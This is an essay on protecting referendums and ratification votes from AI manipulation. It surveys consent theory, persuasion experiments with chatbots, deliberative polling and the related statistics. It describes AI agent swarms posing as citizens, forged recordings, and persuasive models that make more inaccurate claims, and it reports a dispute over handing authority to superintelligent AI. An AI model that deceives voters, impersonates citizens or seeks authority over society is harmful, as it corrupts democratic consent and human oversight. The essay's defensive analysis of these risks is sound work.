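# Designing consent and ratification procedures that resist AI manipulation

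## What a vote of consent is and how AI can corrupt it

In a vote of consent, the people whom a decision will bind say whether they authorise it, as in a referendum on a new constitution, on leaving a union of states or on new powers for a government. Consent here means their approval in a form meant to authorise the decision, so a favourable opinion poll does not count. Ratification is the formal final step that approves a proposed rule or transfer of power and brings it into effect. Consent and ratification can occur separately. A parliament can ratify a treaty without asking the public, and the public can vote yes in a consultative referendum that changes nothing in law. They coincide when a popular vote itself transfers power from one holder to another, and a corrupted vote does the most damage in those cases.

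Artificial intelligence (AI) gives campaigners and governments new ways to corrupt a vote of consent. AI systems can argue with millions of voters individually, pose as thousands of citizens, and summarise public opinion for the officials who frame the question. Most of the proposed defences predate the technology and were designed for slower, more expensive kinds of interference.

### Why approval can authorise power

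The idea that rulers need the agreement of the ruled took its modern form in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Locke started from the premise that people are equally free and each hold authority over themselves. In his view, a government has a right to rule only if each of them has personally consented to transfer that authority to it.

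An account of consent must also explain why a vote binds the people who lost it. When a referendum passes with 51%, the other 49% of voters have refused. Locke answered that anyone who joins a political community agrees in advance to accept what its majority decides, since otherwise joining would commit nobody to anything. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted more than tacit acceptance. He thought citizens had to take an active part in justifying the laws, and that a properly conducted vote would then show the minority that it had misjudged the common good. Both answers assume that the vote is conducted properly. Agreeing to abide by majority decisions does not commit anyone to accept the result of a rigged count, so a corrupted vote wrongs the minority as well as the voters it misled.

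David Hume objected that consent is mostly a fiction, because almost every actual state began in violence. This weakens Locke's account of existing states more than it weakens the case for asking people about a future transfer of power, where a vote can take place. Joseph Raz's theory poses a greater problem for consent. Raz held that an authority is normally justified when its subjects comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Taken alone, that test depends on competence, so a system that governed well enough could pass it without anyone's vote.

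### The dispute of November 2026

A version of this disagreement broke out among the heads of AI companies in late 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the argument that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Like Raz's test, this argument depends on performance. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI,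 said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called the suggestion that he favoured surrendering free will "absurd". He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, and said that speed and efficiency never justified giving up self-determination. He also distinguished governing from completing a task. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) quoted him calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, while his view of AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug is mixed. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), also includes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control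 without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

The account of what Anthropic's staff believe rests on unnamed sources, and Amodei disowns the view. But he, Wang and Sam Altman all now say in public that people should stay in charge of society, though Amodei's phrase depends mostly on the word "legitimate". Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, has described another way a handover could happen. He told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his listeners to reject that consensus. A referendum held in that mood could easily record resignation as approval.

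### A referendum to reason with

Suppose a government asks voters for a standing power to govern through AI-run agencies, in which AI systems would take decisions that officials take now, without returning to parliament each time. All the figures here are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic. Without a campaign, 46% of voters would say yes. An AI campaign reaches half the voters and raises the yes share among them by 10 points, to 56%. The other half stays at 46%, and everyone votes. The result is

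$$0.5 \times 56\% + 0.5 \times 46\% = 51\%,$$

and the proposal passes. More generally, the final share is the starting share plus the campaign's reach multiplied by the shift among those it reaches. The margin is thin. With the same reach, a shift of 8 points would give only a tie, and so would a shift of 10 points among 40% of voters. These are points of yes share. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and a change on that scale need not move the same number of votes.

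This example is harder than an ordinary referendum because the proposed power is a standing one. A later parliament can repeal a bad law, but a standing power strengthens the body that later voters would have to restrain. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has asked that executives not use referendums to override parliament or bypass normal checks and balances, which this proposal comes close to doing.

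### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Whether that 51% amounts to consent depends on how the campaign gained its extra five points. If it sent people accurate arguments and they weighed them, it persuaded them in the way campaigns are meant to. If it sent them forged recordings and messages from invented neighbours, their position looks more like that of a patient whose doctor tricked them into an operation. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), though they agree much less on which influences count as manipulation.

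Philosophers have defined manipulation in several ways. Some treat it as hidden influence, which covers covert campaigns but misses nagging and peer pressure, because the target almost always notices those. Others treat it as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion, and each of these definitions leaves out cases that the other includes. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) raises a further problem for definitions that depend on whether manipulators believe their own arguments, which is that dozens of people may work on a single advertisement. When software writes the messages, there may be no one who either believes or disbelieves the arguments.

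For votes, a definition built around the voters works better. Manipulation is steering opinion, participation or the procedure by means that voters would reject if they knew of them. Manipulated approval is a majority that exists only because of such steering. A dishonest campaign for a proposal that would have won anyway is objectionable, but the majority is real. In the running example, the majority does depend on the campaign, and even a mostly honest campaign could produce manipulated approval. If manipulation accounts for just 2 of the 10 points, removing it lowers the result from 51% to 50%, which is not a majority.

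Some cases stay hard:

- *Framing.* Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Somebody has to choose a wording, so some influence is unavoidable. That doesn't excuse choosing it to get a result, any more than a crowded train excuses a deliberate shove.
- *Emotion.* The "Daisy" advertisement of 1964 showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater might start a war. Noggle notes that critics often treat it as a model of manipulation, yet it is difficult to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Graphic warnings about smoking also work on feeling, and few people mind them. The definition leans towards permitting open appeals like these.
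- *Selective truth.* A campaign can tell pensioners only about faster payments and civil libertarians only about independent audits, with every sentence accurate. Voters who learned that the campaign had fitted the omissions to them would probably object, so concealed selection of this kind falls on the wrong side of the line.

The definition's weak point is the word "would", because partisans tend to reject whatever the other side does. Under a fairer version, people judge a tactic before they know who will use it. In practice, that means writing campaign rules before the campaign starts.

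A majority obtained by manipulation may not authorise anything, because manipulated voters "express no independent will", as the philosopher Assef Sharon puts it (quoted in Noggle). A government that shapes public opinion and then cites it as a mandate has in effect authorised itself.

### Three routes to a corrupted majority

The most familiar route is to change what voters believe. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud. It appeared during the legal silence period before the vote, when rebuttal was structurally impossible, as Giovanola (2026) points out in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*. Its effect on the result is unknown. Giovanola worries as much about "hypersuasion", the tailoring of messages to each person's susceptibilities, and about citizens who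 let AI systems filter and summarise politics for them. In the running example, this route alone is enough if AI persuasion can move people that far, which would have to be measured.

People can also use AI to corrupt a vote by faking participants or drowning out the real ones. In 2025 an air-quality regulator in Southern California considered a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology. The board dropped the plan. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that when staff contacted a sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written them. The company's founder told Canary Media that it had not used AI in that campaign, so AI's role in the comments is disputed.

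A voter roll and a secret ballot keep invented people from voting, but not from taking part in consultations, petitions or the online arguments from which voters infer what others think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that hold lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal and adapt to responses. Planted across many communities, such agents could create an illusion of majority agreement, and people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. Some caution is warranted because Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinion or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes the limits of cost and pace that held such operations back, but this is still a projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*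 (2026) finds that the components are emerging but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

Whoever controls the procedure can decide a vote without changing anyone's mind. Noggle compares manipulating beliefs to a trick and manipulating the situation to a trap, which works by closing off options. In a referendum, the trap can lie in the question, the date, the official information or the software that summarizes public comments. In its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, says the question must be clear and must not suggest an answer, in particular by mentioning the presumed consequences of a yes or a no. The Commission also wants voters to know the legal effect of their vote. "Should government use AI to deliver faster services?" would fail because it mentions a presumed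 benefit, and it would also leave out the standing power that a yes vote would grant.

The political scientist William Riker defended this sort of manoeuvre. He argued that when different voting orders yield different winners, the group has no single will to betray and the chair has no neutral agenda to choose. The argument is weaker for a referendum with two answers, where the order of voting cannot matter, but it still has some force when someone chooses which proposal to put to voters. Even then, the lack of a uniquely correct choice does not make every choice equally legitimate, as Noggle argues in reply about the drawing of electoral districts.

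### Cheaper and more frequent votes

The political scientist David Altman brings all of these routes together in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). He argues that AI lowers the barriers to citizen-initiated votes, in which members of the public put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures. AI can draft the law, find likely signatories, direct volunteers to them and write personal messages for the campaign. This makes such votes cheaper and therefore more frequent. Altman has long regarded them as a safety valve for public discontent, but he now fears that they will become a source of instability.

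David Altman gives the example of a fictional European country in 2029. An AI system with hidden funders detects public anxiety about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportation and organises the signatures within days. Fake personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for it in thousands of forums, and forged audio makes a politician appear to endorse it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis follows. Altman calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and prefers one he calls "Augmented Deliberation", with watermarks on AI content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms.

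The scenario is not evidence that a campaign could move so many people, but the point about the effort of collecting signatures does not depend on it. Collecting them by hand was slow, and that effort was a rough sign that many people cared about the question. When software does the work, the signatures are weaker evidence of that. An executive that wants a standing power could also let friendly groups propose it, which would make the request look like a public demand.

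### The safeguards and the two errors

Several procedures might protect such a vote. A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think on reflection by surveying a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue and question competing experts. A citizens' assembly gives people chosen by lot time to hear evidence and issue recommendations. Tools for AI-mediated deliberation summarise views and draft common statements for far larger groups, though whoever controls the tool may steer the outcome. Competing AI advocates argue opposite sides so that each can expose the other's errors. Limits on targeted and automated messages restrict what campaigns may send and to whom. A cooling-off period delays the vote or the date its result takes effect, which leaves time to discover false claims. Supermajorities, double majorities and repeated votes require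 more than a single narrow win. An electoral authority independent of the government runs or supervises the whole process.

Each of them can let manipulated approval through or cause a false rejection, in which a proposal fails even though voters support it after due consideration. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. If the running example required 60% instead of a simple majority, the campaign's 51% would fall short, but the same proposal would also fail in a country where 55% of voters backed it after months of honest debate. One reason to fear manipulated approval more in this case is that a standing power may be very hard to withdraw, whereas supporters can usually bring a rejected proposal back. That reason is weaker where the existing arrangement is doing serious harm, because every false rejection prolongs that harm.

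## How far AI can move political opinion, and how it does so

How strict the safeguards need to be depends on what an AI campaign can achieve. In the referendum example, a hypothetical campaign reached half the voters and raised the yes share among them by 10 points. Researchers have run many experiments on how much AI changes the opinions of the people it talks to, but only a few on how many people it could draw into a conversation.

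In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group either skips the chat or chats about something neutral. The persuasion effect is the change in average agreement compared with the control group. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100. The number of votes that change depends on how many people cross the midpoint.

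### How large the effects are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and agreement moved by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the AI persuader. The researchers estimate that a system with every advantage they tested would move agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

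Much of this effect does not require a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by the AI. Talking to the model was more persuasive than reading its message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had an effect of roughly 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found even less benefit from interaction, since its interactive and customised messages did not clearly beat a generic one. The effect of text alone matters for a campaign because it is much easier to show people a text than to get them talking.

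Developers can make a model more persuasive without making it bigger. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size were 3.5 points apart, and they differed only in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues also used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Groups with modest means can therefore build a strongly persuasive model,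 and a safeguard that relies on large AI companies refusing political work would not stop them.

Opinions of famous politicians are harder to shift. Lin and colleagues (Nature, December 2025) had voters in three countries chat with AI systems that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less, by 2.3 points according to a co-author in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, or by 1.5 according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

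Lin's team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which comes closest to a referendum. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effects there reached double digits. Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, and most had probably given psychedelics much less thought. A standing power for AI-run agencies would be new to nearly everyone, so the psychedelics result is the better guide to how far AI could move opinion on it.

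### AI against trained human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders. Both argued for the same ten UK policy positions in conversations with strangers, who did not know whether their partner was human. The debaters in the study picked the positions they expected to argue best, and the top performers among the selected and professional persuaders could win £1,000.

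| Human persuaders | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average.

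The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it match the length and pace of the debaters' replies, which cut the lead from 4.1 points to zero. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Even with the restriction, the AI was as persuasive as an elite debater with 16 hours of paid preparation, and a campaign could run as many copies of it as it could afford. A similar limit on campaign chatbots might make them no more persuasive than the best humans, but their effect would still be large.

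AI has become more persuasive relative to campaign advertising as models have improved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found two earlier Claude models about as persuasive as campaign videos. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Four of these were compared with campaign videos, and all four were more persuasive. The study's main measure was the share of people who supported a policy, which is closer to a vote than average agreement is. The chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest effects overall and xAI's Grok the smallest. The contests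 with human experts ended in May 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

### Factual claims as the mechanism

Slowing the AI to human speed also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for argument strength and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

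The 2025 experiments in the UK fit this account. Instructing the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best of eight persuasion strategies, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

These are mostly correlations. Removing the facts tests more directly whether they cause the persuasion. When Lin and colleagues barred their chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, as Science in Poland reported. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes one at a time. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI system argued against it. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on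 a 100-point scale. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points, even though the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

Telling the AI to be brief halved its word count and cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, with no detectable loss of effect, so volume alone does not explain the result. However, the experiment could only have detected differences of about 6 or 7 points, so a smaller loss may have gone unnoticed. The AI seems to persuade by giving a relevant answer to the person's stated reason, and making more claims gives it more chances to do so. Conspiracy theories are also easier to argue against with facts, because the evidence usually contradicts them, whereas a constitutional proposal tends to have good arguments on both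 sides.

The main counter-evidence comes from the comparison of newer models, in which Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as the UK experiments and found no overall gain. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but conversations that urged people to do something specific, such as calling a representative, were more persuasive. They add that forbidding facts may simply make a model worse at its task, in which case the removal experiments would overstate the importance of facts. That objection is weaker for the human-speed condition, because the AI there could still use any argument that fitted. Relevant claims probably explain much of AI's effect on opinion, but telling a model to use more of them does not reliably make it more persuasive.

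### More claims, less accuracy

David Rand, who co-authored both the UK and the election studies, told Science News that a persuader that needs a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In the UK experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

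The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims did not put people off either. In the contests with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied, so voters cannot be expected to filter out the errors themselves.

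### Why information is hard to regulate

Influence through information is harder to call manipulation than exploiting hidden psychological weaknesses, because it can work on people who know about it. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss of effect when they announced the AI's aim in advance. Electoral law could treat AI persuasion as a kind of fraud if it worked by exploiting such weaknesses, but supplying relevant facts is also what an official voter guide is supposed to do. A ban on persuasive AI would remove accurate arguments along with false ones and leave voters with conventional advertising, which is often selective or misleading too.

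There is still something to object to. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and a set of accurate claims can mislead through what it omits. False claims are the clearest case, and the referendum example shows how much can depend on them. Suppose that true and false claims persuade equally well, which is roughly what the contests with human experts found, and that every claim contributes the same amount. If 30% of the campaign's claims are false, they supply 3 of its 10 points. Without them the result is

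$$46\% + 0.5 \times 7\% = 49.5\%,$$

and the proposal fails, so the original 51% was manipulated approval. If only 16% of the claims are false, the result without them is 50.2% and the majority survives. No court could apply this sum, because nobody can tell which claim moved which voter. But it does mean that the legitimacy of a close vote can depend on an error rate that only someone with access to the conversations could measure.

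### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions may not change what they do, including how they vote. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. AI also increased donations in the contest with professional canvassers, where participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

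The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though a modest link could have been missed with so few combinations. The results for individual strategies are more informative. The information strategy changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

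A campaign could therefore win a referendum without changing any minds. Suppose 46% of the electorate favours the proposal, 54% opposes it, and 70% of each side normally votes. If AI raised turnout among supporters to 83%, every 100 electors would cast 38.2 yes votes and 37.8 no votes. The petition effects are about as large as that increase in turnout, but signing a form at the end of a paid chat takes much less effort than voting, and the campaign would have to reach every supporter.

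Researchers disagree about how many votes these shifts in opinion would change. Rand said the effects in the election experiments were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbot changes "how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate but not your view of your own candidate. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Argyle's point applies less well to a referendum, where voters have no candidate to stay loyal to. In the contests with human experts, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different human groups.

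### From paid participants to the electorate

All of these experiments used text, and nearly all paid people to take part. Voters at home can ignore messages that paid participants would read. To estimate how much this matters for advertising, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. At 14%, the 10-point shift in the referendum example becomes 1.4 points and the proposal gets 46.7%. Nobody has a comparable estimate for conversations, which demand more attention than a video but reach only people willing to have them. The effects also fade over time. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the US election experiment, and in the contests with human experts the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

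Getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics is harder still. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with an AI system about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The estimated cost per vote was $48 to $74 across three ways of recruiting people, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot because the researchers cut the video's effect to 1% of its survey value but left the chatbot's unchanged. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches matters more than its effect on each of them.

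A campaign that had to pay for its conversations this way would reach far less than half the electorate. Static AI text could spread much further, but with a smaller effect on each reader. Persuasion could also come through the chatbots people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. The companies that build these assistants can decide which positions their models will argue for, and they would not need to advertise for an audience. Anyone supervising a referendum would have to monitor how the popular assistants answer questions about it, as well as what the official campaigns send out.

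## Deliberative polls as a measure of considered opinion

An ordinary opinion poll taken during an AI campaign reflects the campaign's effect along with everything else voters think. Finding out whether a yes majority would survive closer thought requires an estimate of considered opinion, meaning what people think after balanced information, discussion and time. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 for this purpose. According to *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a page from the Deliberative Democracy Lab, which he directs at Stanford, more than 150 such polls have been held in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

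### How the procedure works

America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it ran:

1. A survey organisation draws a random sample that resembles the population. For Dallas it also recruited a control group of 844 people, who stayed at home.
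2. Both groups answer a first survey before anyone sees the organisers' material. In this case they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. Participants receive a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee vet it beforehand.
4. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups, which averaged 13 people in Dallas. Trained moderators lead each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at their own views.
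5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of competing experts. Groups can also send questions to neutral fact-checkers, who reply during the event.
6. Participants answer the same survey again in confidence. The control group does so over the same period, which shows how far opinion would have moved anyway.

The groups take no votes and do not have to agree, whereas a citizens' assembly ends by issuing recommendations. Because the final survey is confidential, participants also have less reason to go along with the people around them.

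The discussion seems to cause most of the change in opinion. When researchers tested the parts of earlier polls separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The short AI messages in the UK persuasion experiments did change people's opinions, but they argued for one side.

### What changed in Dallas, and what lasted

On 26 of the 47 proposals, majorities of Democrats and Republicans started on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme answer. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 as significantly depolarised after allowing for changes in the control group.

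Some of the shifts were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%, and support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Participants also rated the other party more warmly on a feeling thermometer, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, while the control group barely changed.

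Most of the movement on policy did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. Participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. The researchers reply that a consultation needs people's judgement while the arguments are fresh. A poll for a referendum therefore has to take place close to the vote.

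Voting intentions, however, differed a year after the weekend. In October 2020 participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. They estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 among people in the political middle. The overall estimate explains only a small part of the difference, since a lead 24 points wider implies about 12 points more support for Biden if the extra votes came from Trump. The two groups had done about equally well on most general-knowledge questions beforehand, but people who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing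 politics may differ from others in ways the surveys did not record.

### Comparing raw and considered majorities

A deliberative poll can serve as a check on manipulation if organisers compare the yes share before and after deliberation. A large gap is a warning that the initial result depends on something that does not survive scrutiny. A small gap can also matter a great deal if it changes the outcome. In the referendum example, AI campaigning raised the yes share from 46% to 51%. If a sample began at 51% and ended at 46%, the gap would be only 5 points, but the measure would pass on the first figure and fail on the second.

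Since 2017, Mongolian law has required a deliberative poll before parliament can amend certain constitutional provisions. In the first one, 669 randomly selected citizens met in the capital for two days to discuss possible amendments. *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) reports that support for adding a second chamber to parliament fell from 61% before deliberation to 30% after it. The draft amendment that followed left the second chamber out.

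Neither the organisers nor their main critic attributed the original 61% to manipulation. Large gaps between opinion before and after deliberation are common on subjects that people have rarely had to think through. In a British deliberative poll in 2010, support for full disclosure of politicians' communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. A gap is therefore evidence that the initial opinion was unconsidered, and manipulation is only one possible reason.

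More specific questions can help separate the explanations. The Mongolian survey also included questions about the arguments. The share of participants who thought a second chamber would oversee the first one effectively fell from 70% to 38%, while the share who expected the same parties to control both rose from 43% to 59%. People had apparently noticed a flaw in the proposal. A survey before a referendum could include similar questions about the main factual claims in circulation. If support collapsed mainly among people who had believed a forged recording and then learned that it was fake, manipulation would be the more likely explanation.

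### How large the sample must be

For a simple random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ says yes, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 people and opinion near an even split, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points. If the poll finds a considered yes share of 46%, the range is 41.6% to 50.4%, which does not quite rule out a majority. With about 2,400 people, the margin falls to 2 points and the range narrows to 44% to 48%. Distinguishing 51% from 50% requires a margin of 1 point, which takes about 9,600 people.

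The gap itself can be easier to measure, because the same people answer both surveys and only those who switch contribute to the uncertainty. If 8% of a sample of 500 move from yes to no and 3% move the other way, support falls by a net 5 points with a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If 20% move from yes to no and 15% move the other way, the net fall is the same but the margin is 5.2 points, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

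Group discussion makes the true margins of error wider. People in the same small group hear the same speakers, so their final answers are not fully independent. If we assume, for illustration, that answers within groups of 13 have a correlation of 0.05, 500 participants provide about as much information as 313 independent ones. The margin on the final yes share rises from 4.4 to 5.5 points. These margins don't include errors that arise because some kinds of people decline to take part. Such errors were less of a concern in Mongolia, where 85% of the people invited completed the weekend.

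Samples of several thousand would be expensive to bring together in one place. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes an online alternative that Fishkin's team tested, in which 962 Americans discussed climate policy by video in 104 small groups. An AI-assisted system moderated, giving speakers 45-second turns, prompting quiet members and asking each group whether it had covered the arguments on both sides. Republican support for many of the proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more, so depolarisation does not seem to require meeting in person. About 240 groups of ten would be enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points, before allowing for the effect of discussion. Meeting online saves on hotels and travel but adds another AI system that somebody could tamper with.

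### DeliberationBench

Deliberative polls can also provide a standard for judging AI's influence on opinion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares how people's views change when they talk to an AI system with how other people's views changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. People who disagree about taxes or climate policy cannot easily agree on which way an AI system should move opinion, but they might agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to change it.

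The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics concerned the design of AI chatbots, and the others included taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for an average of ten minutes. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The models were told only not to reveal their name or maker, and were not instructed to persuade anyone.

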